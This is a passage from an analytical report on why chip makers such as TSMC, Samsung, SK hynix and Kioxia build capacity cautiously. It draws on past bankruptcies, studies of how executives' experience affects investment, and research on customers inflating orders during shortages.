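| Memory makers, 2023 | Net losses of about KRW 9tn at SK hynix and $5.8bn at Micron; operating loss of nearly KRW 15tn at Samsung's chip division | All three survived and kept their fabs |
| Intel, 2021–25 | Net loss of $18.8bn in 2024; about $50bn of debt | It cancelled or delayed several fabs; the US government took a stake of about 10% |
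| Wolfspeed, 2025 | Debt of about $6.5bn | Bankruptcy; it emerged within three months with about 70% less debt |

The memory makers that failed all did so during or just after a glut. But a glut lowers prices for every memory maker, so it doesn't explain why some failed and others survived.

Hynix, now SK hynix, failed mainly because of its borrowing. In 1999, when it was still called Hyundai Electronics, it merged with LG Semiconductor under heavy political pressure. Columbia Business School (2008) reports that Hyundai paid KRW 6.1 trillion for a business worth KRW 1.3 trillion. DRAM prices began to plunge in 2000. S&P Global Ratings' *Summary* attributes the company's default in October 2001 to the downturn combined with its high debt, much of which was due in 2001 and 2002.

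Rescuing Hynix took several attempts. In January 2001 Korean banks agreed to buy $2.23 billion of its maturing bonds, and a $4.4 billion package followed in May, according to the Star-Bulletin (2001). In June Hynix raised $1.25 billion by selling shares to foreign investors, who soon lost most of their money. The autumn package, which the Taipei Times (2001) put at $6 billion, included exchanging KRW 4 trillion of debt for shares. About a year later Hynix needed another rescue, and creditors exchanged KRW 1.9 trillion of debt for shares, according to The Irish Times' *Creditors approve bailout for chip giant Hynix*.

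These exchanges relieved debt overhang at the expense of the original shareholders and, at least initially, the banks. The banks ended up with almost 74% of Hynix's shares, according to Euromoney's *Korea*, and one of them, Korea Exchange Bank, lost $845 million. The original shareholders lost nearly everything. Euromoney's *Same start, different outcome* nevertheless predicted that all creditors would recover their money in full after the restructuring ended in 2005. Both accounts can be right if the banks' new shares later gained enough value to make up for their early losses.

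The rescue also hurt Hynix's rivals. Critics said it kept surplus DRAM on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea’s Hynix Corporation*. In April 2002 Micron agreed to buy Hynix's DRAM business, but Hynix's board rejected the deal. The US Department of Commerce concluded that the South Korean government had directed banks to save the company. In a separate subsidy case, the European Union investigated measures that included a KRW 800 billion loan and a $600 million export guarantee, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex. A chip maker that builds too much therefore can't count on a weaker competitor's bankruptcy to end the glut, because governments may keep the competitor's fabs running. The losses may then last longer than a simple model would predict.

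Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, also had good technology and too much debt. It had expanded before the glut of 2007 and received state support in 2009. In 2011 DRAM prices collapsed again, and the strong yen raised its costs relative to those of its Korean rivals. Large loans and bonds were about to fall due when it filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. Micron bought Elpida for ¥200 billion, most of which went to creditors in instalments. The previous owners lost the company, but Micron kept its fabs in production, so little of the industry's capacity disappeared.

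Qimonda's main weakness was its technology. The German company, spun off from the chip maker Infineon in 2006, formed its memory cells in deep trenches in the silicon. Most of its rivals stacked the cells above the surface, a design that was easier to shrink. Qimonda was switching to a new design when prices collapsed, so its costs were high and it needed money. A €325 million rescue plan was too small, and the company filed for insolvency in January 2009. Texas Instruments later bought the tools from Qimonda's newest American fab for $172.5 million, a small fraction of their original cost.

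Weak technology and overbuilding both contributed to Intel's retreat from expansion. In 2021 its new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, began a plan to catch up with TSMC and make chips for other companies. Intel spent more than $90 billion on plants and equipment from 2021 to 2024, while its yearly revenue fell from $79 billion to $53 billion. Its manufacturing processes had fallen behind, so it lost sales of its own processors and attracted few large outside customers. In 2025 Gelsinger's successor, Lip-Bu Tan, cancelled planned factories in Germany and Poland and told employees that Intel had invested "too much, too soon".

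Even that judgement depends on when one makes it. In July 2026 Wei said on TSMC's earnings call that AI agents were reviving demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that are Intel's main product. Intel might therefore have found buyers for some of the capacity it cancelled, if its manufacturing processes were good enough.

Wolfspeed comes closest to having failed through overbuilding alone. The American company makes chips from silicon carbide, a material that handles high voltages well and is useful in electric cars. It built a large fab in New York and a materials plant in North Carolina, mostly with borrowed money. Sales of electric cars then grew more slowly than it had expected, and Chinese suppliers cut their prices. Its debts reached about eight times its annual revenue, including about $2 billion that a customer, Renesas, had paid in advance for future supplies. Wolfspeed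 also had trouble getting its new fab into full production, so overbuilding wasn't the only cause even here. It is also a poor comparison for TSMC or Samsung, which have never depended nearly as much on lenders.

The memory makers' losses in 2023 show how much a strong balance sheet helps. Samsung's chip division lost more money that year than Qimonda or Elpida ever did, yet nobody doubted that the company would survive. It borrowed KRW 20 trillion from its own display subsidiary and kept investing. SK hynix was more exposed, with debts that exceeded its cash by roughly KRW 20 trillion at the end of the year. But lenders kept financing it, and within two years HBM had made it more profitable than ever.

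These cases are stronger evidence against heavy borrowing than against building new fabs. Qimonda and Intel also suggest that a company can fail by falling behind in technology, and keeping up requires constant investment. Bankruptcy is therefore a risk of building too little as well as too much, which makes the losses less unequal than they first appear. The main exception is extra capacity for a process the company already has. Building less of it won't leave the company's technology behind, and AI customers were short of this kind of capacity in 2026.

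### Wei's "big disaster"

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked about a possible AI bubble. In a widely quoted reply, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous". TSMC was about to invest $52 to $56 billion, and if it did so carelessly, he said, "that will be a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies they supply, and had also checked the cloud companies' finances.

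Thompson thinks the remark explains TSMC's behaviour. In his view, TSMC avoids the disaster by building less, which leaves its customers to bear the risk of a shortage. If one occurs, they lose revenue that doesn't appear in any accounts, but they won't go bankrupt for lack of chips. He calls this policy "extremely rational" for TSMC.

Wei sounded less fearful in his full answer than in the quotation. He said the cloud companies had convinced him that AI was helping their businesses and that demand looked endless to him, but he didn't know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row. He was also explaining a budget about a third higher than the previous year's. The remark is good evidence that TSMC's managers think about the cost of overbuilding, but not that they cut the 2026 budget because of it.

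One objection is that TSMC is too rich to fear disaster. In the middle of 2026 it held $110 billion in cash and securities. It doesn't need this money to build, because in 2025 its operations brought in about NT$1 trillion more than it spent on plants and equipment. Its operating margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 60.3%, so revenue could have fallen by 60% before it made an operating loss, even if it couldn't have cut any costs.

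More building would make that cushion thinner. Suppose TSMC spends $75 billion a year for three years, puts 62% of it into tools and the rest into buildings, and writes off the tools over five years and the buildings over twenty. Depreciation would then add about $32 billion a year to its costs, before any older charges expire. Even if the new fabs brought in no extra sales, revenue would have to fall about 40% from its mid-2026 level before TSMC made a loss, and it would still have its cash. That would be a much worse slump than any in the company's history, including 2001, when revenue fell by about a quarter.

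The objection therefore holds for bankruptcy, but a company can suffer badly without coming close to it. If revenue fell by a quarter after the same unsuccessful expansion, TSMC's gross margin would drop to about 30%. TSMC has told investors to expect at least 56% over a full cycle and has promised a steadily rising dividend. Shareholders would lose a large part of their investment, and some managers would probably lose their jobs. Wei could reasonably call that a disaster. But these losses grow roughly in proportion to idle capacity, so most of them are already included in the newsvendor calculation, which still favors building generously at TSMC's margins.

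The memory makers have even more cash but less protection from a fall in prices. Samsung and SK hynix together held more than KRW 329 trillion in November 2026, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix Cash Hits $223B* (Lee, 2026). Memory prices fell by about four-fifths in the glut of 2007 and by even more after 1995. Although SK hynix's margin of 80% is higher than TSMC's, a repeat would wipe out its profit in a year or two, even if it sold as many chips as before. It could survive on its savings for some time, unlike Hynix in 2001.

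Fear of bankruptcy doesn't explain very well how the four companies behaved after the last slump. It does explain why SK hynix and Micron cut spending so deeply in 2023, when they were losing money and borrowing. But in 2024, SK hynix roughly doubled its spending and Micron raised its by 16%, although both still had sizeable debts. Part of that was a rebound from very low levels, and Micron still spent much less than in 2022. TSMC and Samsung, which had by far the strongest finances of the four, kept their budgets flat.

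## Memory of past downturns: learning, experience and company rules

TSMC and Samsung could easily have afforded to build more capacity in 2024. People often explain their restraint by saying that chip makers remember past gluts, and journalists explained Kioxia's modest spending plans the same way in 2026. But "memory" can mean at least four things here, and which companies would be cautious, and for how long, depends on the meaning.

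Established chip makers may be cautious because they have learned from the industry's history. Chip makers have been through seven downturns since 1985, so a sensible planner allows for another. If this explains their caution, new companies should be just as cautious, because anyone can look up the same history. The caution should also stay steady over time, because one more boom or slump hardly changes a forty-year average.

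Managers may instead give too much weight to the slumps they lived through. Two companies with the same data will then plan differently if their managers have had different careers. The caution should be strongest just after a slump, fade as good years follow, and end when those managers retire.

A company can also turn a bad experience into a rule. It might limit capital spending to a share of revenue, or tie bonuses to profit margins, which fall when a fab stands idle but not when customers can't get enough chips. Such a rule can keep the company cautious after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left, until the board changes it.

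Chip makers may be cautious even if none of them learned anything from past downturns. If gluts bankrupt the companies that expand capacity most boldly, the survivors will be those that were cautious all along. The industry then becomes more cautious after each round of failures and stays that way until bolder companies enter.

### Investors and chief executives

The best-known evidence on lived experience comes from households. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2009, published 2011) used surveys of American families' finances, which run from 1960 to 2007 in the published version. People who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. The comparison allows for age and survey year, so the result doesn't just reflect general gloom in bad years.

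These people also expected lower stock returns. Those who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. So experience seems to have changed what people expected from particular investments, not only their general willingness to take risks. A manager who had suffered through a slump in ordinary DRAM might therefore still be willing to invest boldly in HBM.

Recent years influenced people most, but early experiences still mattered decades later. A simple version of this idea shows what it would mean for chip makers. Suppose a manager gives a weight of 1 to the first year of a career, 2 to the second, and so on. After n years, the k-th year makes up this share of the total:

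k / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Thirteen of the years since 1985 belong to the seven downturns. The table shows how much of each manager's attention those years would get.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who started in 1985 | 39% | 34% |
| Manager who started in 2010 | 49% | 33% |
| Manager who started in 2020 | 70% | 25% |
| Whole record since 1985, every year equal | 33% | 31% |

At the end of 2023, all three managers would have been more pessimistic than the record justified, the newest by far the most. After three good years, the two older managers' expectations are close to the record and the newest is too optimistic. Slumps are so frequent that almost anyone senior enough to run a chip maker has lived through several. Experience should therefore make a large difference only for a few years after each glut.

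Studies of chief executives mostly find that bad experiences make them more conservative, though often about borrowing rather than building. *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, by Malmendier, Tate and Yan, compared 343 chief executives of large American companies, 132 of whom were born in the 1920s and grew up during the Great Depression. The Depression group borrowed less than the tax benefits of debt justified, and relied on their companies' own cash rather than issuing shares. Malmendier and colleagues expected such managers to pass up good projects only if they needed outside money. Such caution would hardly restrain a chip maker that can pay for its fabs out of profits.

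*Looking in the Rearview Mirror* (Dittmar and Duchin, 2016) bears more directly on decisions to build. Dittmar and Duchin followed the careers of more than 9,000 managers and identified those who had worked at another company while it was in financial trouble. The trouble had to be at another company because a company's own past losses could limit its spending whatever its manager remembered. About 24% of the chief executives had such a past. Goyal (2016), in a CFA Institute summary of the study with the same title, reports that their companies had 7–13% less debt, 5–12% more cash and 5–10% lower capital spending than others. The effect was larger if the trouble was recent or had happened more than once, while good experiences had hardly any effect.

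Dittmar and Duchin also found stronger effects in poorly governed companies. This suggests that some of these managers were overreacting, because a watchful board would have little reason to overrule caution based on good judgement.

Economic conditions at the start of a career also seem to affect how executives invest. In *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, Schoar and Zuo (2011) assembled the full careers of 2,058 chief executives, 21% of whom turned 24, the usual age for a first job, in a recession year. When companies changed between a chief executive from this group and one from outside it, capital spending and research spending were each lower under the recession starter by 0.4% of the company's assets. Profitability was about the same. Chief executives who had started in a boom were no different from the rest.

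Schoar and Zuo don't claim that starting a career in a recession caused all of the difference. A board that wants to save money may pick a thrifty chief executive, so part of the difference may come from the board. Chief executives who started their careers in a recession also held less cash, which doesn't look cautious, although tax may explain it.

There is less evidence on company rules. Schoar and Zuo describe a study by John Graham and Krishnamoorthy Narasimhan of companies whose presidents were already in office when the Depression began. These companies reduced their debt afterwards, but borrowed more again in the 1940s once those presidents had left. Their caution about debt seems to have come from the president rather than from a lasting company rule.

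### Disasters that people survive

A bad experience can also make people bolder. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied 1,508 American-born chief executives and the natural disasters that struck their home counties when they were 5 to 15 years old. Compared with companies whose chief executives had no such experience, the debt ratio was 3.4% higher if the disasters had killed a moderate share of the local population and 3.7% lower if they had killed an extreme share. Companies led by those who had seen moderate disasters also held less cash, made more acquisitions and were more likely to go bankrupt. Bernile and colleagues inferred each executive's experience from the county of birth, so they must have got some wrong, but random errors of this kind would normally hide an effect rather than create one.

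Gopalan, Gormley and Kalda (2020), in *It's not so bad*, found something similar for bankruptcy itself. They identified 718 American companies that shared a director with one of 261 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1994 and 2013. They compared each of the 718 with similar companies over the four years before and after the filing.

The companies that shared a director took more risk afterwards. Their net debt (debt minus cash) rose by 4.1 percentage points of assets relative to the comparison group, mainly because their cash fell by 3.4 points. Their cash flows became more volatile, and their yearly chance of failing rose by 1.1 percentage points. When Gopalan and colleagues compared them with all other companies, they still found the fall in cash, but the rise in net debt was no longer statistically significant.

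A common shock to both companies is an unlikely explanation, since 86% of the pairs were in different industries. Companies that had stopped sharing the director before the bankruptcy did not change, nor did companies whose director left soon after it.

The increase came mostly after quick, cheap bankruptcies, with little change after long, expensive ones. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that directors learned that financial distress costs less than they had feared. Dittmar and Duchin found the opposite for executives. Gopalan and colleagues suggest this is because an executive in a failing company often loses a job and a lot of money, while a director may lose very little. If so, the effect of a past downturn depends on how much the people who now make the decisions lost in it.

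The history of chip failures therefore doesn't clearly teach caution. Hynix nearly collapsed in 2001, but the employees who stayed saw it recover and eventually become one of the most profitable companies in the world. All three large DRAM makers stayed profitable through the mild slump of 2019. Samsung then raised its chip spending from KRW 22.6 trillion in 2019 to KRW 47.9 trillion in 2022. Pandemic demand explains much of that increase, but the mildness of the 2019 slump could have contributed.

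### How much experience could explain

All of these studies cover American households or companies in general, not chip makers. The closest evidence from a similar industry is the display-plant study by Huisman and colleagues, in which a model of the price cycle accounted for the manufacturer's decisions to build. This is consistent with managers having learned how their industry's cycle works, but the study didn't measure their experience.

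The average effects still help show how much managers' experience could matter. TSMC's capital spending was $29.8 billion in 2024. If its managers' experience had reduced that by 5–10%, the company would otherwise have spent $31.4 to $33.1 billion. Had capital spending grown as fast as revenue that year, it would have been about $39.5 billion. An effect as large as Dittmar and Duchin's would explain between a sixth and a third of the gap between that figure and actual spending. Schoar and Zuo's estimate would explain much less, because 0.4% of TSMC's assets was only about $0.7 billion.

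Chip slumps are deeper than most, so the effect on chip makers could be larger than these averages. But many people help decide a $30 billion budget, which should limit the influence of any one person's fears.

The method Dittmar and Duchin used would be hard to apply to chip makers, whose leaders have often spent their whole careers at one company. Hiroo Ota, who became Kioxia's president in April 2026, joined the business in 1985, when it was part of Toshiba, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia Names New President ahead of Earnings Release* (2026). Kwak Noh-jung of SK hynix joined its predecessor, Hyundai Electronics, in 1994. Both men lived through the same downturns as their companies, so their cases can't be used to separate personal memory from company memory.

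### Kioxia's restraint in 2026

Kioxia is the chip maker reporters most often describe as cautious because of its past. In June 2026 it planned capital spending of about ¥470 billion a year on average from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028, according to TrendForce's *Kioxia Targets ¥470B Yearly Capex in FY26–28, Up 66% from FY25* (2026). That was below its earlier peak of ¥510.4 billion, even though flash prices were rising by more than 50% in a single quarter.

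TrendForce's *Kioxia Adopts Cautious Capex Despite NAND Upcycle* (2026), citing the Korean outlet Global Economic News, attributes Kioxia's caution to an earlier downturn. In 2022 the company committed ¥1 trillion to expanding its plant at Yokkaichi in central Japan, but demand then fell and it lost money for five quarters in a row. Chiang (2026), in *Memory makers lift capex as Kioxia holds spending to defend NAND lead*, also attributes Kioxia's caution to earlier downturns.

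This is the journalists' interpretation. Kioxia itself gave a strategic reason, saying it opposed excessive spending to gain market share, according to Newsquawk's *Kioxia (285A JT) says NAND flash prices are expected to rise further*. Yu (2026), in *Kioxia keeps NAND capex in check as AI inference reshapes SSD demand*, reported that the company was prioritizing long-term agreements, newer technology and more efficient use of its Japanese fabs over rapid expansion. A company might choose these priorities whether or not it had been hurt by a past glut.

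Kioxia also had less need for new buildings because two of its newest fabs were only about half used, and it could add capacity by installing tools there. Spending at the earlier peak probably included more construction, so comparing the totals probably understates how much equipment ¥470 billion now buys.

Better technology further reduces the need to expand. Kioxia expects worldwide demand for flash storage, measured in bits, to grow by 22% a year from fiscal 2025 to 2028, or about 82% in total. Its next generation of flash stores 59% more bits per unit of area than the current one. If Kioxia moved all its production to the new generation, it could keep its market share with only about 14% more wafer area. It will need more equipment than this suggests, because it won't complete the move by 2028 and taller stacks of memory cells take longer to make, but a modest budget can still support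 much of the growth.

Kioxia's planned average spending looks cautious compared with the company's past peak and present profits, but it is 66% above fiscal 2025 spending. That increase is slightly larger than the 62% that Samsung forecast for its chip division in 2026.

Kioxia's spending since June strengthens the case for caution. In the quarter to September 2026, it spent ¥84.6 billion, against the ¥101.3 billion analysts expected (卜, 2026, *铠侠Q3营业利润环比飙升57%，资本开支大幅不及预期，Q4利润指引也低于预期*). That is about ¥340 billion a year, while operating profit was nearly ¥2 trillion a quarter. One slow quarter may only reflect late deliveries. Kioxia and its production partner, Sandisk, had earlier announced plans to invest more than ¥5 trillion in Japan over six years, which would require much faster spending.

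Kioxia's use of its profits only partly fits the research on managers who have been through financial distress. It repaid ¥523.1 billion of loans early, as one would expect from people who remember being in debt during a slump. But managers who feared another slump like 2023's would more naturally have kept the remaining cash, and in August Kioxia spent ¥800 billion, about 1.7 years of planned capital spending, on buying back shares. In October it announced its first dividend and a policy of returning all surplus cash to shareholders, as 日本時事新聞's *キオクシアHD、初の配当は1株90円 中間期純利益2兆1979億円* (2026) reported.

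The painful expansion of 2022 may well have influenced Kioxia. But the half-empty fabs, the denser chips and a wish to keep prices high could have led it to set the same budget even without that experience.

### Companies that remembered and built anyway

SK hynix's spending suggests that past downturns are not the main influence on how quickly chip makers expand. The company has the worst history of the surviving DRAM makers. It needed repeated rescues after 2001 and lost about KRW 9 trillion in 2023. Yet it roughly doubled its spending in 2024, while TSMC and Samsung kept theirs flat, and it plans another large increase in 2027.

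The company had better prospects in HBM than its rivals, so this doesn't prove that the past had no effect, which may show in its finances instead. Its large savings target fits the studies of managers, although it also plans a very large payout to shareholders. Zuhair, in *Memory Suppliers Are Actually Worried the Demand Boom Won’t Last ‘Too Long’*, relays a Korean report that the glut after the pandemic had made SK hynix and Samsung wary of building too much. According to the same article, neither company was expected to change its expansion plans.

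SK hynix also shows that a rule meant to impose discipline can stop limiting spending in a boom. Its plan to invest about 30% of revenue would force deep cuts in a slump, but in the boom of 2026 it would have let the company budget for more chipmaking tools than it could probably get.

Samsung seems to have drawn a different lesson from downturns. It was new to DRAM in the slump of 1985 and kept building while it lost money, so it had capacity ready for the shortage of 1988. In 2019, when the industry's memory sales fell by a third, Samsung cut its chip spending by only about 5%, while SK hynix cut by about a quarter. Samsung also kept spending in 2023. It did cut back during the financial crisis, and announced a record KRW 11 trillion for chips only in May 2010, when the recovery was well under way. But Samsung could reasonably conclude from its history that slumps are a good time to build.

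That lesson would explain 2023 better than 2024 and 2025, when Samsung held back as the market recovered. Its chip spending barely changed for four years, while the division's revenue first fell by a third and then nearly doubled. This looks like a fixed budget, whether or not Samsung had a written rule. A company with a fixed budget seems timid in a boom because it is still spending the amount that seemed bold in a slump.

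Samsung has often expanded capacity more boldly than its rivals and has never come close to failing, which also counts against the idea that only cautious companies survive gluts. Hynix survived because its creditors rescued it. Gluts seem to have removed companies with heavy debts or weak technology, and the remaining companies are strong enough to expand boldly.

TSMC in 2009 is a strong counterexample. Its sales in the first quarter were less than half those of a year earlier, and management planned to cut capital spending from $1.9 billion in 2008 to about $1.5 billion. In June its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive at the age of 77. He had worked in the chip industry since the 1950s and had lived through many slumps. He soon raised the budget, and TSMC spent about $2.7 billion in 2009 and $5.9 billion in 2010. The new capacity came in time for the smartphone boom.

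Orders were already recovering by the summer of 2009, so any chief executive might have raised the budget somewhat. Chang also had a founder's authority, which few managers have when they want to spend heavily in a bad year. But his long experience clearly didn't make him timid, and someone who has seen many slumps end may be quicker to believe that the current one will end too.

TSMC's history therefore gave it a good reason to invest through the weak market of 2023 and 2024, but it didn't. Its most recent experience favored caution, because orders had fallen after it spent heavily in 2021 and 2022. If recent events count most, that experience explains the flat budget of 2024 better than the events of 2001 or 2009 do.

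### Why remembered gluts don't prevent new ones

One objection is that chip makers overbuilt in the 1990s, again in 2006 and 2007, and again in 2010, so either they forget past downturns or remembering them doesn't restrain them much.

Inexperience partly explains past overbuilding, since many of the companies responsible had been through few downturns. Several Taiwanese firms entered DRAM in the 1990s, and Qimonda became an independent company only in 2006. This explanation does not apply to today's three large DRAM makers, which have all been through at least five downturns.

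A company that remembers a glut still doesn't know how much its rivals will build, and being careful can't protect it when demand collapses, as it did in 2001 and 2022.

Fading memory is probably the larger part of the answer. In the table of weights, a manager who started in 2010 goes from much too gloomy at the end of 2023 to roughly realistic three years later, and would become too optimistic after a few more good years. Fading memory can therefore produce both hesitation after a glut and overbuilding before the next one. Greenwood and Hanson found a similar error among shipowners, who expected good times to last longer than they did.

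The idea that memories of past downturns fade quickly fits both the flat budgets of 2024 and the record budgets of 2026, but it can't also explain a permanent reluctance to build. It implies that building too much in the late 2020s is a greater concern than building too little.

### Telling memory apart from the value of waiting

Even a company with no past could have good reason to delay a fab until it knew more about demand. Chip makers' behaviour since 2023 fits both this explanation and the influence of past downturns fairly well, because the memory of the glut faded over the same years in which delay became more expensive. Uncertainty hardly fell, judging by how wrong the forecasts for the 2026 memory-chip market were. That counts a little against the value of waiting as the whole explanation, but rising prices could have made expansion worthwhile despite the uncertainty.

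A change of chief executive is a better test. If a chief executive retires on a planned date, the outlook for demand is the same the day after as the day before, so the value of waiting gives no reason for the budget to change. Lived experience does give a reason if the successor has had a very different career. TSMC in 2009 comes closest to this case, and its budget did change, though toward bolder spending. Kioxia's handover in April 2026 is little help because Ota and his predecessor, Nobuo Hayasaka, are both veterans. With so few companies and so few changes at the top, collecting a useful sample would take decades.

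Internal planning papers would be a quicker way to distinguish between these explanations. If companies had learned from the record, their estimates of the chance of a glut would be similar. If managers gave too much weight to their own experience, estimates would differ between people who had the same data. If a company rule were responsible, the spending limit would stay the same when the forecast changed. Such papers seldom become public, except in lawsuits.

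A contract that covered nearly all of a fab's loss in a slump would remove uncertainty about demand as a reason to wait. Kioxia wants to sell half of its output under long-term agreements by 2028. If those agreements protect it against a slump and it still builds slowly, memory of past downturns or a wish to keep prices high would explain its caution better than uncertainty about demand. Managers might also hold back because customers may not honour the contracts when prices fall.

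## Demand signals: forecasts, orders and advance payment

A chip maker that approves a fab in 2026 needs to know how many chips its customers will want around 2030. The customers know more than anyone else, but they have a reason to exaggerate. A customer that forecasts too little may run short of chips, but if it forecasts too much, the manufacturer pays for the idle fab and the customer may benefit from lower prices. Manufacturers therefore discount these forecasts, which could explain why they build less than customers ask for.

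### How a shortage inflates orders

Customers exaggerate their orders more in a shortage, because a larger order can get them a larger share of the chips. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this the rationing game. In its model, a manufacturer that can't fill every order divides its output among customers in proportion to what they ordered.

Suppose three customers need 40 chips each, but the manufacturer can make only 90 and divides them in proportion to orders. If each customer orders 40, each gets 30. If one orders 64 and the others still order 40, the first gets the 40 it needs and the others get 25 each. The others then have a reason to raise their own orders. But to get 40 chips, a customer has to order 1.6 times the average of the other two orders, and all three can't do that at once.

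If all three customers stop at 80, each still gets 30. The manufacturer now has orders for 240 chips and seems to be meeting 38% of demand, although it is meeting 75%. When it expands its output to 120, the customers have what they need and cancel the rest of their orders. Half the order book disappears, even though nobody's needs have changed. If the manufacturer had believed the orders and built for 240, half its capacity would now be idle.

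*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) showed that dividing scarce chips in proportion to orders may lead to no stable outcome, in which case a customer can justify an order of any size. Orders stay within limits only if customers risk having to pay for chips they don't need. In the example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the manufacturer can fill every order, and that customers must then accept everything they ordered. A missing chip costs a customer 50. If an unwanted chip costs 10, each customer orders 100. If it costs 20, each orders 50, and at 25 or more each orders the 40 it needs.

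Customers inflate their orders mainly when demand is already high, so orders swing more than sales. The swings grow along the supply chain because distributors receive inflated orders from their customers and then inflate their own orders to manufacturers. Lee and colleagues concluded that orders placed in a shortage can have "little or even negative informational value" for planning capacity.

A manufacturer can remove the reward for exaggerating orders by offering every customer the same amount and dividing whatever the smaller ones don't want among the rest. With 90 chips and needs of 20, 40 and 60, the customers would get 20, 35 and 35, and none of them could gain by asking for more. But a customer with a very profitable use for the chips would get no more than one with a poor use. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Lariviere and Cachon (1999) proved that no allocation rule can both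 make customers order honestly and maximize their total profits. According to Lee and colleagues, companies such as General Motors and Hewlett-Packard have instead allocated scarce products by past sales. Allocating chips this way would disadvantage a young AI company whose needs double every year.

TSMC's customers probably gain less from inflating their orders than the customers in the example, because TSMC doesn't seem to divide wafers by order size alone. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so that the supply of general-purpose processors and AI chips stayed in balance.

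Lariviere and Cachon also found that when customers inflate their orders, even well-chosen capacity will look far too small beside them. Some of the best-known measures of the AI chip shortage may therefore overstate its size, because they compare supply with orders or requests. Samsung could fill only about 70% of its DRAM orders in late 2025, and SK hynix said a year later that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Both shortages were real, since buyers also paid much higher prices.

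### Hoarding in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people exaggerate less than perfectly rational customers would, but do so more often. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Chen, Su and Zhao paid people to act as two retailers competing for one supplier's output. The players inflated their orders much less than the theory of perfectly rational players predicts. In *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, Chen and Zhao (2015) made demand uncertain and found that players were also less truthful than the theory predicts. In experiments described by ZLC, a logistics research centre in Zaragoza, Spain, players misreported their needs under every allocation rule, even when honesty would have served them best, and reduced their own profits as a result. A better allocation rule may therefore reduce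 exaggeration without ending it.

Some people hoard even when no one is competing with them for supply. *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, a 2015 study by John Sterman and Gokhan Dogan, used a game in which each player had one supplier and one customer. Final demand was constant and known to everyone, and suppliers had no capacity limits. The best plan was to order the same amount every time, but most players ordered too much and then cut back, and 22% of them placed orders more than 25 times as large as demand, according to an article from MIT Sloan. Professional buyers with budgets are unlikely to go that far, but the result shows that a manufacturer can't assume a huge order reflects either real need or a clever strategy.

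Evidence from real businesses shows a smaller effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined orders for 3,251 products from 73 stores with a common supplier over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up stock. These rushes raised the study's measures of how much orders vary relative to sales by 6% to 19%. The effect could be larger among buyers of AI chips, because they are few and compete with each other. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* presents a model of imperfect reasoning in which orders grow as capacity shrinks and as the number of customers falls.

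Manufacturers can build too much capacity if they take inflated orders at face value. In *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays*, participants played a supplier whose customers inflated their orders when goods were scarce. The participants ended up with excess capacity and high costs, and did worse when capacity took a long time to build. Planning for less demand than customers' orders imply protects a chip maker from this mistake, but it is hard to know how much less to plan for.

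### What happens to a chip maker's own forecasts

Chip makers also send forecasts to the companies that supply their machines, and many of those forecasts prove wrong. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) followed 3,031 forecast orders from one of the largest chip makers to 78 toolmakers between September 1999 and July 2001. The chip maker forecast its needs at least two years ahead but usually made a firm order only three to six months before delivery, and it could cancel at any time before an order became firm. Only 53.2% of the forecast orders became firm.

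Much of the gap may have been honest error, because the chip market collapsed during the last part of the study. But the toolmakers responded as if they distrusted the chip maker. They delivered more slowly if it had often cancelled orders or changed delivery dates. In an upturn, each additional percentage point in the cancellation rate lengthened delivery by about 1.6 days. The chip maker retaliated by cancelling more of its orders with toolmakers that had delivered late.

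Distrust of forecasts can therefore reinforce itself. A supplier that doubts a forecast waits for a firm order and delivers late, so the customer pads its next forecast, which gives the supplier more reason to doubt it. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated that one such supplier behaved as if a cancelled order cost about twice as much as a delay, and holding unsold equipment about three times as much as a delay. A chip maker that fears an idle fab more than a missed sale is cautious in a similar way, although the supplier was deciding when to start work on individual machines rather than whether to build a fab.

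In *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, Ren (2003) found that honest forecasts are more likely when two companies expect to keep doing business and exaggeration is easy to detect. TSMC's relationships with its customers fit the first condition well, and the company has worked hard to make exaggeration easier to detect.

### Wei's sum of truths

Customers' forecasts can add up to far too much demand even if nobody exaggerates. On TSMC's July 2026 call, an analyst asked how the company decided how much to build. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC has to make its own judgement, which he admitted might be wrong.

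If three chip designers compete to supply a data centre that needs 100,000 processors, and each expects to win, their forecasts add up to 300,000. TSMC makes chips for nearly all the main designers, so it is better placed than most suppliers to notice the overlap.

TSMC checks what it hears about demand against what its customers are building. Wei said it was looking at the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. 박 reported that by October it had sent a team to the United States to check power supplies and construction. It also reviews its customers' finances. After allowing for all this, it still estimated that demand exceeded supply.

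These checks are good at finding chips that would sit in a warehouse next year. They are much less useful for predicting demand in 2030, because most of the data centres that would use a new fab's output don't exist yet. An inspector also can't tell whether a finished data centre will earn enough for its owner to build another.

So far, TSMC has underestimated demand. It may have discounted its customers' forecasts too heavily, or the customers' forecasts may also have been too low. If the first explanation is right, distrust of forecasts contributed to the shortage, but TSMC doesn't publish the forecasts that would show which is right.

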